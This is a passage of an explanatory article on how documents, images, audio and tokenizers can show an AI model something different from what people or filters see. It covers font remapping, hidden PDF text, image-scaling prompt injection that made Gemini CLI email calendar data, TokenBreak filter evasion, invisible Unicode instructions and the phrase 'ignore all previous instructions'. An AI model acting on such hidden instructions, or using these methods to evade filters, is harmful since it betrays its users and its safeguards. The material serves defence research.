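PromptGuard, a classifier for detecting prompt injection, received only the extracted text and missed a large share of the attacks. Models that used only the file's structure also did poorly when tested on matched copies. A hybrid that used both text and structure had the best credible result, an F1 score of 0.960 out of 1 on 2,919 test documents. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.

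A simple word-counting model did even better, with perfect scores, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't accept the result. The model failed their checks for shortcuts, which suggests that it had learned the wording of the benchmark's attacks.

In all 973 test pairs, the hybrid gave the file with the hidden instruction a higher score than its harmless twin. When it judged each file separately, it was right 95.9% of the time. The lower figure is the relevant one because a working filter has no harmless twin for comparison. That figure comes from one-page documents generated from 14 templates, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian say it doesn't establish that the detector would work broadly on real files or on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

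### Fonts on web pages

A web page can supply its own font, and the browser will draw whatever shapes that font contains. The text in the page's HTML, which programs read, stays the same. In 2025, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* as a way to give a model instructions the user can't see.

The browser-security company LayerX reversed the arrangement and hid the dangerous words from the model. The HTML of its demonstration page contained harmless fan fiction about a video game and a passage that looked like random characters. The page's styling hid the fan fiction from visitors, and a custom font displayed the passage as readable English. Visitors saw an invitation to find an "easter egg" by typing a command that would have given an attacker control of their computer. The extracted text was therefore unsound, because it contained a story that visitors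 couldn't see, and incomplete, because it lacked the instructions they could see.

In December 2025, LayerX asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma whether the page was safe. All 11 assistants said it posed no security concern, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps. The test covered only assistants that fetched a page's HTML without displaying the page in a full browser, so it doesn't support LayerX's conclusion that a font can compromise "every AI system in the market".

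LayerX reported the problem to seven of the companies. Microsoft accepted the report, opened a case the next day and asked for the full 90 days before publication. According to LayerX, only Microsoft fully addressed the issue. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in late January 2026 because the attack relied too heavily on social engineering, or tricking a person into doing the damage. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the company behind Dia ruled the problem outside the scope of their security programmes, and Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) covered the finding that March and called the responses disappointing.

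The companies are right that the assistant runs nothing and that a person can find bad advice on any website. But the person in this scenario asked the assistant because they were suspicious, so it was acting as a safety check, and it approved a page after reading different text from what the person saw. LayerX's most modest recommendation, that an assistant shouldn't call a page safe if it can't display the page or inspect its fonts, would have dealt with this.

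LayerX doesn't describe Microsoft's fix or report testing it, and nobody appears to have published a repeat test of all 11 assistants. Malwarebytes advises people to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. But with a remapped font, copying would pick up the random characters instead of the visible command, so the user would have to type it out or send a screenshot.

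Some writers want this mismatch. *Sans AI* (MacWright, 2026) examines a tool from RMIT University in Australia meant to protect writing from programs that collect text for AI companies. In its web mode, the tool replaces each letter with an arbitrary code with no standard meaning and supplies a font that draws the code as the original letter. A person sees normal prose, while a scraper gets a row of empty boxes. The tool also inserts a notice, invisible to sighted visitors, that tells AI systems not to read the text.

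Screen readers also use the underlying text, so the tool makes the writing unreadable for blind visitors. The PDF standard includes a separate text path partly for blind readers, so corrupting it to confuse a model also stops them from reading the document.

### Do newer models notice?

The 11 assistants in LayerX's test didn't display the page. An AI agent that can run programs has more options, and Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026) describes what several such agents did with remapped legal documents. Tritium, which makes document software for lawyers, ran the tests with a group called LegalQuants.

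The testers began by scrambling all the text behind a document while leaving its appearance unchanged. GPT-5.5, working as an agent at high reasoning effort, solved the scrambling as if it were a simple cipher. It also found clues to the real letters, which the testers had left in the font. After the testers removed the clues and made the mapping harder to decode, the leading agents turned the pages into images and used OCR to read them. Free versions of some models did much worse and invented contents for the document, including one that named "Google, Inc." as a party to the agreement.

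Changing less of the document worked better. In one version, the testers scrambled only the words that extended a confidentiality agreement to a company's successors. Some systems, mainly cheaper ones, then gave the wrong answer when asked whether the agreement covered successors. In another, the page showed Maryland as the state whose law governed the contract, while the underlying text had Delaware. Every system tested answered "Delaware" when the contract was a Word file, and most did when it was a PDF.

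Tritium's explanation is that a page of nonsense gives an agent a reason to spend time displaying the document and running OCR, while ordinary English, such as the word "Delaware", doesn't. This is plausible, but Tritium doesn't report how many systems it tested or how often it repeated each test, so the results show what can happen, but not how often.

An agent may also notice the hidden text and use it anyway. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz to Claude and to OpenAI's agent Codex and asked each for a full answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. The PDF's text layer also contained a sixth problem and several odd instructions addressed to AI systems.

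Both agents solved the sixth problem, though they noted that it wasn't on the visible page. Neither followed the odd instructions, and Codex's answer sheet said it treated the notes as "document content, not instructions". The agents solved the extra problem because it looked like part of the job. Neither gave a sixth answer on an otherwise identical quiz without the hidden text. Howard ran each version only once per agent, so this too is a single example that can't show how often the problem occurs.

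### Reading the rendered page

One remedy is to have the model read an image of the page instead of the text layer. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) recommend this for security-sensitive uses, after testing PDFs with remapped glyphs on six platforms. Most systems that extracted text returned the wrong words, while systems based on OCR were robust. The researchers also bypassed a check that the preprint site arXiv uses to detect PDFs made with the typesetting system TeX, by changing metadata and fonts without altering the page's appearance.

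However, the picture has to replace the text, not just accompany it. According to their documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic give the model both when handling PDFs. If they did so in Liu and Ming's study, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 received a correct picture of each page and still repeated false text from 21 and 15 of the gaps, respectively.

The image also has to resemble what the user saw. Two viewers can display an ambiguous PDF differently, so the image a service renders may not match the user's screen. Even if it does, software can still change it before the model receives it, for instance by shrinking it.

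#### Comparing the text with the picture

Murray's program PhantomLint compares a document's text with what appears on the page. It first searches the text for phrases that resemble known hidden prompts. When it finds one, it makes an image of the smallest area of the page that should contain the phrase, runs OCR on that area and lists any words in the text but not in the image. It reports a hidden prompt if those words overlap with the suspicious phrase. The method doesn't depend on how somebody hid the words, and it doesn't flag an article that openly quotes a prompt.

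Murray tested it on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one and in all 26 documents made for the purpose. Among 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, it raised three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.092%. Two came from OCR errors on non-English letters, and the third came from a passage deliberately set in very small type.

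The perfect detection score is probably too optimistic. Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list of suspicious phrases. PhantomLint also stops if the extracted text contains nothing suspicious, so a contract that displays "Maryland" but extracts as "Delaware" wouldn't trigger the comparison. It doesn't look for visible words that are missing from the extracted text either, so it tests soundness but not completeness. Murray's test of malicious fonts was also limited, because it used a font that drew every character as a blank, which hides text but doesn't replace one word with another.

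Comparing everything on every page would catch more, but it would take longer. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it runs OCR only on suspicious passages. Liu and Ming found that turning an academic paper into images and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds.

#### Cheaper checks

Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that inspects a PDF's structure without displaying it, in less than 0.3 seconds per paper. It looks for conditions that make a mismatch possible, such as replacement text, undrawn words and fonts with missing information. It flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had written its rules for those files.

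Liu and Ming then ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers to see how often it flagged ordinary documents. Warnings about semantic overrides or hidden text appeared on less than half a percent of the files in either collection. Font-decoding warnings appeared on 0.24% of the web PDFs but 6.81% of the academic papers, or about 320 of them. Liu and Ming examined 30 of these warnings by hand, and all were harmless. Most came from papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that often embeds fonts without a ToUnicode map. The scanner correctly detected that an extractor would have to guess at the letters, but it couldn't tell an old font from a malicious one. Liu and Ming therefore suggest using it to choose files for closer inspection, not to block them.

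Tritium checks the font itself. Its prototype draws a fixed set of 80 letters and digits in the document's font, runs OCR on the drawing and compares the result with the expected characters. The score is

accuracy = 1 − d/n

where n is the number of characters and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A font that swaps only capital M and D gets two characters wrong, for a score of 1 − 2/80, or 0.975. Anything below 1 is grounds for suspicion. This catches a misleading font before anyone has to compare whole pages, but one OCR mistake on an honest font would also trigger it. The prototype covers only unaccented letters and digits, and Tritium says that it can't guarantee detection.

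Filters that delete hidden text are the least complete option. OpenDataLoader, an extractor advertised as protecting against prompt injection, removed text that was nearly zero in size, squashed flat or on a hidden layer. This closed only three of the 11 hidden-text gaps and left several gaps in the other families open. Kimi's service usually dropped whole hidden paragraphs, but it often kept a few hidden characters at the end of a visible review code, and the model then answered with the longer code.

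A filter can't delete all invisible text, because that would also erase the text layer of scanned documents. OneOffTech adds that small type has no natural cut-off between invisible and readable, so the filter's designer has to choose a minimum size.

#### When a service stops using the picture

Gemini's web chat was exposed to none of the gaps on one-page files and seemed to be reading images of the pages. Liu and Ming tested whether it always did so by adding harmless pages before the test page. At 40 and 80 pages, it repeated none of the false text. At 120 pages, it was exposed to 21 of the 25 gaps, more than Gemini's API was exposed to on one-page files.

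The service probably switches to text extraction for long documents, perhaps because processing an image of every page is expensive. Liu and Ming could observe only the change in behaviour, not its cause. The service gives the user no sign of the change. Someone who tested it on a short file would have had good reason to trust it with a long contract, where a person is also less likely to read every page and catch the difference.

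## Why can a vision model see a different picture from the one a person sees?

AI systems often shrink an image before the model receives it, and the smaller copy can show something different from the original. This can happen to a photograph, a screenshot or a PDF page converted to an image.

Early image models needed images shrunk because they accepted only one size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at nine popular models in *Seeing is Not Believing*, and all of them had a fixed input size, such as 224 × 224 pixels for the classifier VGG19. One set of sample models for self-driving cars took images of 200 × 66 pixels. None of the cameras recommended for them produced that size, so developers had to resize every frame.

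### What resizing keeps

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one pixel from the original for each pixel in the smaller image. To shrink an 800 × 800 image to 200 × 200, it keeps one pixel in four along each row and one row in four. Only 40,000 of the original 640,000 pixels, or 1 in 16, affect the result.

Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, usually two along each axis. Bicubic resizing uses four along each axis, or 16 in total, and gives the closest ones the most weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a limit on the share of pixels that can affect the smaller image. If the image shrinks by a factor β in each direction, and the method combines σ pixels along each axis, the share r satisfies

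r ≤ (σ/β)²

| Method | Pixels combined along each axis (σ) | Largest share used when β = 4 | Largest share used when β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | all, with unequal weights | 1/4 |

These figures apply to resizing in the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries. Pillow, another library, combines more pixels the more it shrinks an image, so its bilinear and bicubic methods don't skip any. Two programs that use "bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different pictures from the same file.

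Averaging loses information too, even when it uses every pixel. Suppose a program replaces each pair of pixels with their average brightness. The pairs (100, 100) and (80, 120) both become 100. A person may see flat grey in the first image and a faint stripe in the second, but nobody can tell from the average which pair produced it.

Skipping pixels can also create a pattern that wasn't visible before. A row of pixels that alternates between black and white looks grey from a distance. A program that keeps every second pixel turns the row entirely black or entirely white, depending on where it starts. This effect is called aliasing. A faithful copy needs at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern, according to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing. The program takes only one sample per black-and-white cycle, so it can't distinguish the stripes from a solid colour.

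Quiring and colleagues identified aliasing as the cause of image-scaling attacks. If only a small share of an image's pixels determines the scaled-down version, someone who controls those pixels controls what the model receives. The rest of the image can still look normal to a person.

### Sheep that became wolves

Xiao and colleagues first demonstrated the attack in 2019. In one example, a person saw a sheep, but Baidu's image-recognition service identified a grey wolf with a confidence of about 0.94. The service classified its input correctly, because the smaller image it received showed a wolf. An adversarial example exploits the way a particular model interprets a picture, whereas this attack can work on any model that receives the same resized image. A more accurate classifier would identify the wolf with greater confidence.

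A larger test used 935 photographs of things other than sheep, altered so that a sheep would appear after resizing. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer for every image. Microsoft Azure gave more mixed results, but tagged over 60% of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. None of the four companies had published its resizing method, so secrecy hadn't protected them. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began work on fixes. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

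Web browsers also resize images, and the researchers made a picture that changed when browsers shrank it. They warned that two people could open the same scanned contract and see different terms, as with the bank transfer that was both a PDF and a TIFF.

The suggested defences were fairly modest. A service could reject any image that wasn't already the right size, but most websites have to accept pictures of many sizes. It could remove random rows or columns before resizing, with some loss of quality. It could also compare the range of brightness in the image before and after resizing. In one example, an ordinary photograph scored 0.96 for similarity to its smaller copy, while an attack image scored 0.50.

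### Defences that change the resizing

Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the scaled-down image made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer and a person looking at the full-size image missed the hidden picture. The second condition matters because an attacker who didn't need to fool a person could upload the hidden picture directly.

In one study, 36 people tried to identify what they saw in the attack images. They missed most of the hidden pictures in images that OpenCV or TensorFlow would shrink by more than a factor of five. They always noticed the hidden picture when the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear or bicubic scaling. Those attacks usually still fooled the classifier, but they had to alter so much of the image that the change was obvious.

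One of the recommended defences was area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block with equal weight. The researchers designed new attacks against it that changed the classifier's answer every time, but the hidden picture was visible in every attack image. Area scaling is slower than nearest-neighbour resizing and can blur details that the model needs.

The other main defence cleans the image before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels that the method won't use. This restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved it for about 99% of ordinary ones. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change roughly 40% of the surrounding pixels before attacks began to work, and changing even 20% left clear traces.

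Other researchers preferred to detect the attacks. *Decamouflage* (2020) objected that the defences from Quiring and colleagues could be incompatible with existing resizing methods and could reduce image quality. Quiring and colleagues had argued that detection alone isn't enough, because a system still has to do something with the images it rejects. Cleaning an image lets the service continue, while detection can reveal that somebody is attacking it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) gives another example of detection's use, searching training images for ones that someone has altered.

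### Hidden instructions in production systems

The early attacks made a classifier give the wrong label. By 2025, models could read text in pictures and call tools, so a hidden picture could contain instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes images that looked harmless at full size but revealed a prompt injection when software shrank them. Many newer models no longer require a fixed image size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

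The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The testers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, and used Zapier's default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. When the user uploaded an image, the model followed the hidden instructions and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

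The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI assistant Genspark. The post gives no success rates.

A preview of the smaller image could have exposed the instructions before the model acted, but Gemini CLI had no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed the original, full-size image instead. That could be worse than showing nothing, because a careful user would inspect it and find no problem.

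Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user what the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools. Trail of Bits considers it more important that systems require explicit confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive tool call. Requiring confirmation also protects against visible instructions, which even a perfect resizing method would leave in place.

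The post advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable, which partly conflicts with the earlier recommendation of area scaling. The 2020 experiments support area scaling as a defense against hiding one photograph inside another. They didn't test hidden text, and a model may still read a few faint words in an image too distorted to pass as a wolf.

Google's reply is available only second-hand, in AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, which summarizes a press report. Google reportedly acknowledged the findings but said they weren't a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because the user had to override safety settings. This fits Trail of Bits' account, in which the automatic approval came from Zapier's default settings, not Gemini CLI's. The reply is a reasonable answer to the calendar theft, but it doesn't address Vertex AI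 Studio, where the model received a different picture from the one the user saw, regardless of how tool calls were approved. Neither Google nor Genspark appears to have announced a change to how it resizes images.

### How often does it work?

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to measure the success rate on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their software repeatedly adjusted each image in response to the model's answers. They used 20 images and ran 100 trials with each of two search methods. One method succeeded 87 times and the other 91 times.

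These figures are weak evidence about resizing. The paper's abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%, and compares it with 32.1% for attacks that didn't adapt, but neither number appears in the results section. The paper also reports no control test in which the model received the same images without resizing, so some of the changes might have influenced the model even at full size. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible based on a numerical distance between images, without asking anyone to look at them.

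Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a better design in a later study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 types of scene to make 300 test images. They showed a model each image at 512 × 512 pixels and again at 64 × 64, and asked what text it could see. They counted an attack as successful only if the model failed to report the instruction in the larger image but reported it in the smaller one, which excludes images whose text was already readable at the larger size.

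The attack succeeded an average of 58.75% of the time across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, with similar results on each. The researchers didn't use these models to create or choose the images, so the attack transferred to models it hadn't been tuned for. Images from an existing generator that can embed text in scenes succeeded 41.08% of the time.

However, the effect depended heavily on extreme shrinking. The average success rate fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 × 224 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. A 64 × 64 image is about the size of an icon, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not a typical setting. They show that a model reads an image differently at two sizes, but they don't claim that people would miss the text in the larger image, so their test doesn't establish that a person and a model see different things.

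The models usually didn't act on the hidden instructions they could read. In a separate test, AI agents used web pages that contained the images. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, versus 37.33% for the comparison images, but took a related harmful action in only 4.00%, versus 2.33%. GPT-4o took such an action in 3.67% of cases, versus 1.67% for the comparison images. An attacker who can try thousands of times may still find a 4% success rate useful.

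### Checking several sizes

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether ordinary image processing would stop the attack, using 100 images and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without a defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded. Area scaling, a median filter and a blur each reduced the success rate only to 67%. Randomly masking parts of the image left it at 68%, and JPEG compression followed by area scaling raised it to 69%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

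This seems to contradict the 2020 results, probably because the hidden content is different in kind. The older attacks depended on a small set of influential pixels, and averaging or replacing those pixels destroyed the hidden picture. In the newer images, the letters seem to be part of the broad pattern of light and dark, which a good resizing method is supposed to preserve. Blurring removes the fine texture that distracts from the letters but leaves the letters visible.

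The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in an image at different sizes. It makes one 512-pixel view and nine smaller ones, using three sizes and three resizing methods. If text is missing from the large view but appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. Zeeshan and Satti had also suggested comparing several sizes but didn't test it.

The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on one group of images and tested it on another. Of the 70 attack images in the test, 43 (61.4%) worked without the defence, and 17 of those (24.3% of the 70) still worked with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 matched harmless images.

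In another test, the attacker had access to the detector and one round of training to evade it. Of 40 new attack images, 42.5% succeeded without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector rejected 27.5% of all the attack images, down from 40.0%, but it stopped 11 of the 17 attacks that would otherwise have worked, about the same proportion as in the first test. Learning to evade ScaleGuard seems to have made the hidden text harder for the model to read.

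This is encouraging, though a real attacker could continue for more than one round. With only 40 images, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining success rate is 5.0% to 27.5%. A stricter test of whether the model had read the text gave lower success rates throughout. By that test, ScaleGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

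The lack of false alarms is also less certain than it looks. Even if ScaleGuard wrongly rejected 4% of harmless images, it would still accept 70 in a row about one time in 17. That error rate would be noticeable on a busy website. ScaleGuard also has to process ten views of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

### Two pictures, one input

ScaleGuard looks for text that appears when an image shrinks. A detail that a person sees can also disappear before the model receives the image. In the terms used earlier for PDFs, hidden instructions make the model's version unsound, and a missing detail makes it incomplete.

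In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that show an extreme case of this. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two, so the correct answers to "how many marks are there?" differ, but after resizing the two images are identical down to the last bit. The researchers call a pair certified after checking that everything the model receives about both images matches, including details such as the image dimensions.

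Two different images can shrink to the same smaller copy, just as (100, 100) and (80, 120) have the same average. Adding a difference that averages to zero, such as (−20, +20), changes the original image but not the smaller copy. The resizing software that the researchers examined stores its weights as whole numbers, which let them find differences that cancel exactly. Rounding an approximate solution failed in all 72 attempts, each time leaving about 1% of the output values different.

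#### What the theorem proves

Under the theorem, if two images reach a model as identical data, and the model has no other access to the originals, its answers must follow the same probabilities for both. Nothing the system does afterwards with that data can tell the images apart, whether it reasons for longer, is instructed to look again, or takes a vote among many answers.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose a model has to judge the statement "there are three marks", which is true for the first image and false for the second. If it accepts the statement with probability *p* for the first image, it must do the same for the second. It is therefore right with probability *p* on the first and 1 − *p* on the second. Its average accuracy is

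½ × (*p* + 1 − *p*) = ½

This holds for any value of *p*, so even a better model does no better than a coin toss. If one-fifth of the pairs in a test were certified, no model could score above 90%, even if it answered everything else perfectly.

The two images must be identical when they reach the model. If they differ at all, some program could tell them apart, even if current models can't. A program can tell a certified pair apart only if it gets new information from the originals, such as a higher-resolution close-up of the marks.

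#### Where such pairs exist

The researchers proved that every resizing method of this kind has differences that cancel out when it shrinks a sufficiently large image. But pixels in a real image have a limited range, normally 0 to 255, and some differences are far too large to fit. For shrinking by a factor of 1.5, the bicubic method would need a change of more than five billion brightness levels anywhere away from the image's edges.

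They examined 20 configurations that used bicubic resizing. For 17 of them, their method could construct pairs of different images that become identical after resizing, and they proved that it couldn't for the other three. All 17 shrank the image by a whole-number factor, such as two or three, and the three exceptions used other factors. The proof applies only to this method, so two different images could still become identical in those three configurations because of how the software rounds its results.

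In tests on three models, all 45 constructed pairs matched, and none of the 147 control pairs did. One model cuts an image into nine tiles and adds a small overview, so its pairs had to match in all ten pieces. The researchers could compare the models' answers directly for 18 pairs and found no differences.

Area scaling doesn't solve this problem, though it works well against hidden photographs. At whole-number factors it simply averages the pixels in each block, and Cakiroglu and colleagues found exact matches at every factor for which they could reproduce the software's calculations. Passing images to the model at their original resolution avoids this particular construction.

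#### Ordinary mistakes

The theorem explains why a model fails on a certified pair, but not why it miscounts objects in an ordinary photograph. The detail needed to count them might have disappeared during resizing, or the model might have received it and failed to use it. Cakiroglu and colleagues don't estimate how often either happens. They cite an audit in which a second model attributed 86.9% of a strong model's errors on visual mathematics to perception, but the second model couldn't check what visual information the first one had received.

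Certified pairs also seem unlikely to occur by chance. Few natural images have a size that leads to the right kind of shrinking, so the researchers first resized 200 benchmark images. These produced 48 certified pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight of them.

The researchers hoped that a score calculated from the model's input could identify ordinary cases that needed a closer look. On 1,280 items from existing tests, choosing the best response for each item would have raised accuracy by about 5.8 percentage points over always keeping the first answer. Using their score raised it by only 0.1 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

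### Sound

Audio can have the same aliasing problem because a recording is also a series of samples. Suppose software reduces a recording from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000, which can represent tones only up to 8,000 hertz. If the software just discards two of every three samples, a 10,000-hertz tone turns into a 6,000-hertz one. Resampling software normally prevents this by filtering out tones above 8,000 hertz first.

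There is little public evidence on whether anyone can use this against an AI system. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that could deliver prompt injections, but gives no measurements. Trail of Bits had left voice systems for future work in its post. An older attack, DolphinAttack, used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that people couldn't hear, but it exploited how microphones respond to ultrasound, not the resampling of a recording.

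## When do a text filter and the model behind it read the same characters differently?

A filter and a model can read the same characters differently when they split the text differently, or when only one of them receives a cleaned copy. A language model receives numbered tokens instead of letters, and many filters are small language models with their own tokenizers.

### How tokenizers choose the pieces

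A tokenizer can use only the pieces in a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds this list from a large collection of text. It starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and adds the joined pair to the list, until the list reaches a set size. To split new text, it applies the same joins in the order it learned them.

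WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest of the word. Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the split whose pieces' probabilities have the highest product.

Suppose a vocabulary contains "pen", "peng", "guin" and "uin", with probabilities of 0.002, 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.0001. WordPiece takes the longest matching piece first, so it splits "penguin" into peng + uin. Unigram chooses the split with the highest product of probabilities, which is pen + guin, because 0.002 × 0.0004 is eight times 0.001 × 0.0001. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports that the BPE tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 produces p + enguin.

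A word with *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps between them, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so the word can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. "Cat" has four: cat, c + at, ca + t and c + a + t. "Penguin" has 64, and "revolution" has 512.

A tokeniser's vocabulary limits how a word can be cut into tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example vocabulary containing "re", "ol", "ution", "revolution" and the single letters. It allows nine of the 512 possible ways to cut "revolution". Real vocabularies contain far more pieces, and the number of valid cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text.

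A word can often be split into tokens in several ways, but a tokenizer normally produces only one of them, the canonical tokenization. Decoding any valid split gives back the same word. For example, the tokens peng + uin decode to "penguin", but Llama 3's tokenizer encodes "penguin" as p + enguin.

### A small filter in front of a large model

Suppose a filter blocks messages about penguins, and somebody types "pengiun". A large model's training data contains many misspellings, so the model probably recognizes the word. But the filter's tokenizer may split it into pieces that the filter never learned to associate with penguins. If so, the filter approves the message and the model answers it.

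The AI security company HiddenLayer showed in June 2025 that people can cause this kind of failure deliberately. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) reported that small changes to words could get text past filters for prompt injection, toxic language and spam, while the intended recipient still understood it. Filters with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable, but those with Unigram tokenizers weren't. The model family usually determines the tokenizer, so a company can avoid the problem by choosing a filter from a family that uses Unigram. The researchers also proposed an extra layer of protection for existing filters.

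Two tokenizers can split the same text into quite different numbers of tokens. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) took 100 random sequences of 20 tokens from the filter model DeBERTa and gave the same text to the tokenizer of Llama Guard, a larger safety classifier. Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average, or about 35 per sequence. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary sentences.

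### Unusual tokens for unchanged text

A model can also respond differently to the same text when it is split into non-canonical tokens. Geh and colleagues found that three open models still understood such input but sometimes complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Their explanation is that a model learns to understand word fragments because the enormous amount of text in its main training contains many of them, while safety training is much smaller and may not carry over to unusual splits.

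Chat users can't choose the tokens, because the service's tokenizer produces them from the text. Only someone running the model or using an API that accepts token numbers could deliver this input. Anyone running an open model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so the risk matters most for services that accept token numbers from outsiders.

Such a service could convert incoming tokens to text and tokenize it again. Geh and colleagues object that this loses information, because different token numbers can stand for the same text. They counted 8,381 conflicting pairs in Google's Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The loss may matter to a researcher who needs a particular token, but the model would still receive only its canonical tokens.

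### Characters that people can't see

Unicode includes many characters with no visible shape. Some join neighbouring letters, and others control the direction of text. They stay invisible in plain text, without the layout tricks that hide words in a PDF. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a table stored as plain text, and kept 130 that had no visible effect.

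One group, the tag characters, mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a harmless demonstration file. The file displays as a pair of empty square brackets but also contains the blog's name in tag characters. Several readers instead saw a row of accented letters and symbols, apparently because their software misidentified the text encoding.

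*Out of Sight* (2026) explains that invisible characters can reach the model as token numbers. Tokenizers don't discard a character for being invisible, and many can break an unfamiliar character into bytes and give each byte a token.

A model can receive characters without understanding them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models from two companies with instructions written in invisible characters. Without tools, the models complied at most 17% of the time. Tools made the hidden text much easier to use, because a model that can run code can decode characters it doesn't recognise. A filter without tools might therefore miss an instruction that an agent with tools can decode.

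#### Cleaning the text before anything reads it

Normalization converts different ways of writing the same character into one. Unicode allows "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Normalizing to NFC generally produces the single character, and NFKC also replaces many decorative or full-width letters with plain ones. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends normalizing text before it reaches the tokenizer, along with removing invisible characters and checking for look-alike letters.

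These steps solve different problems. NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, and it leaves tag characters unchanged. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) compared ways of removing hidden marks from text in 40 languages. It found that replacing look-alike letters with a common form left every inserted invisible character in place, while re-encoding the text through copy and paste removed them all.

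Both the filter and the model need to receive the cleaned text. If only the filter's copy is cleaned, the filter approves text without the hidden characters, but the model receives text that still contains them. If the cleaning happens after the filter, an invisible character can split a word when the filter reads it and be gone when the model reads it. Software must also decode any escaped characters in JSON before cleaning the text.

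*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) suggests logging every character that cleaning removes and sending an alert if the original text contained suspicious ones. It also recommends testing whether the filter's tokenizer and the model's tokenizer handle unusual characters the same way. Cleaning alone can't guarantee this, because two tokenizers can still split clean text differently.

#### What careless cleaning breaks

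Many invisible characters have ordinary uses. Persian uses one to keep certain letters apart within a word, and some emoji use another to combine several people into a family. The flags of Scotland, England and Wales are each a black flag followed by tag characters, so deleting all tag characters makes the three flags identical. NFKC can also change a number by turning "10²" into "102".

Some people deliberately add invisible characters to their own text. The study of 235 characters was meant to find a way to check whether someone had trained a model on particular documents, and *Out of Sight* uses invisible characters to protect web pages from AI crawlers. *Reverse CAPTCHA* therefore recommends removing the specific patterns that can encode hidden messages, rather than whole categories of characters. A filter for Persian or Hindi also needs different rules from one that handles only English.

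### Training on random cuts

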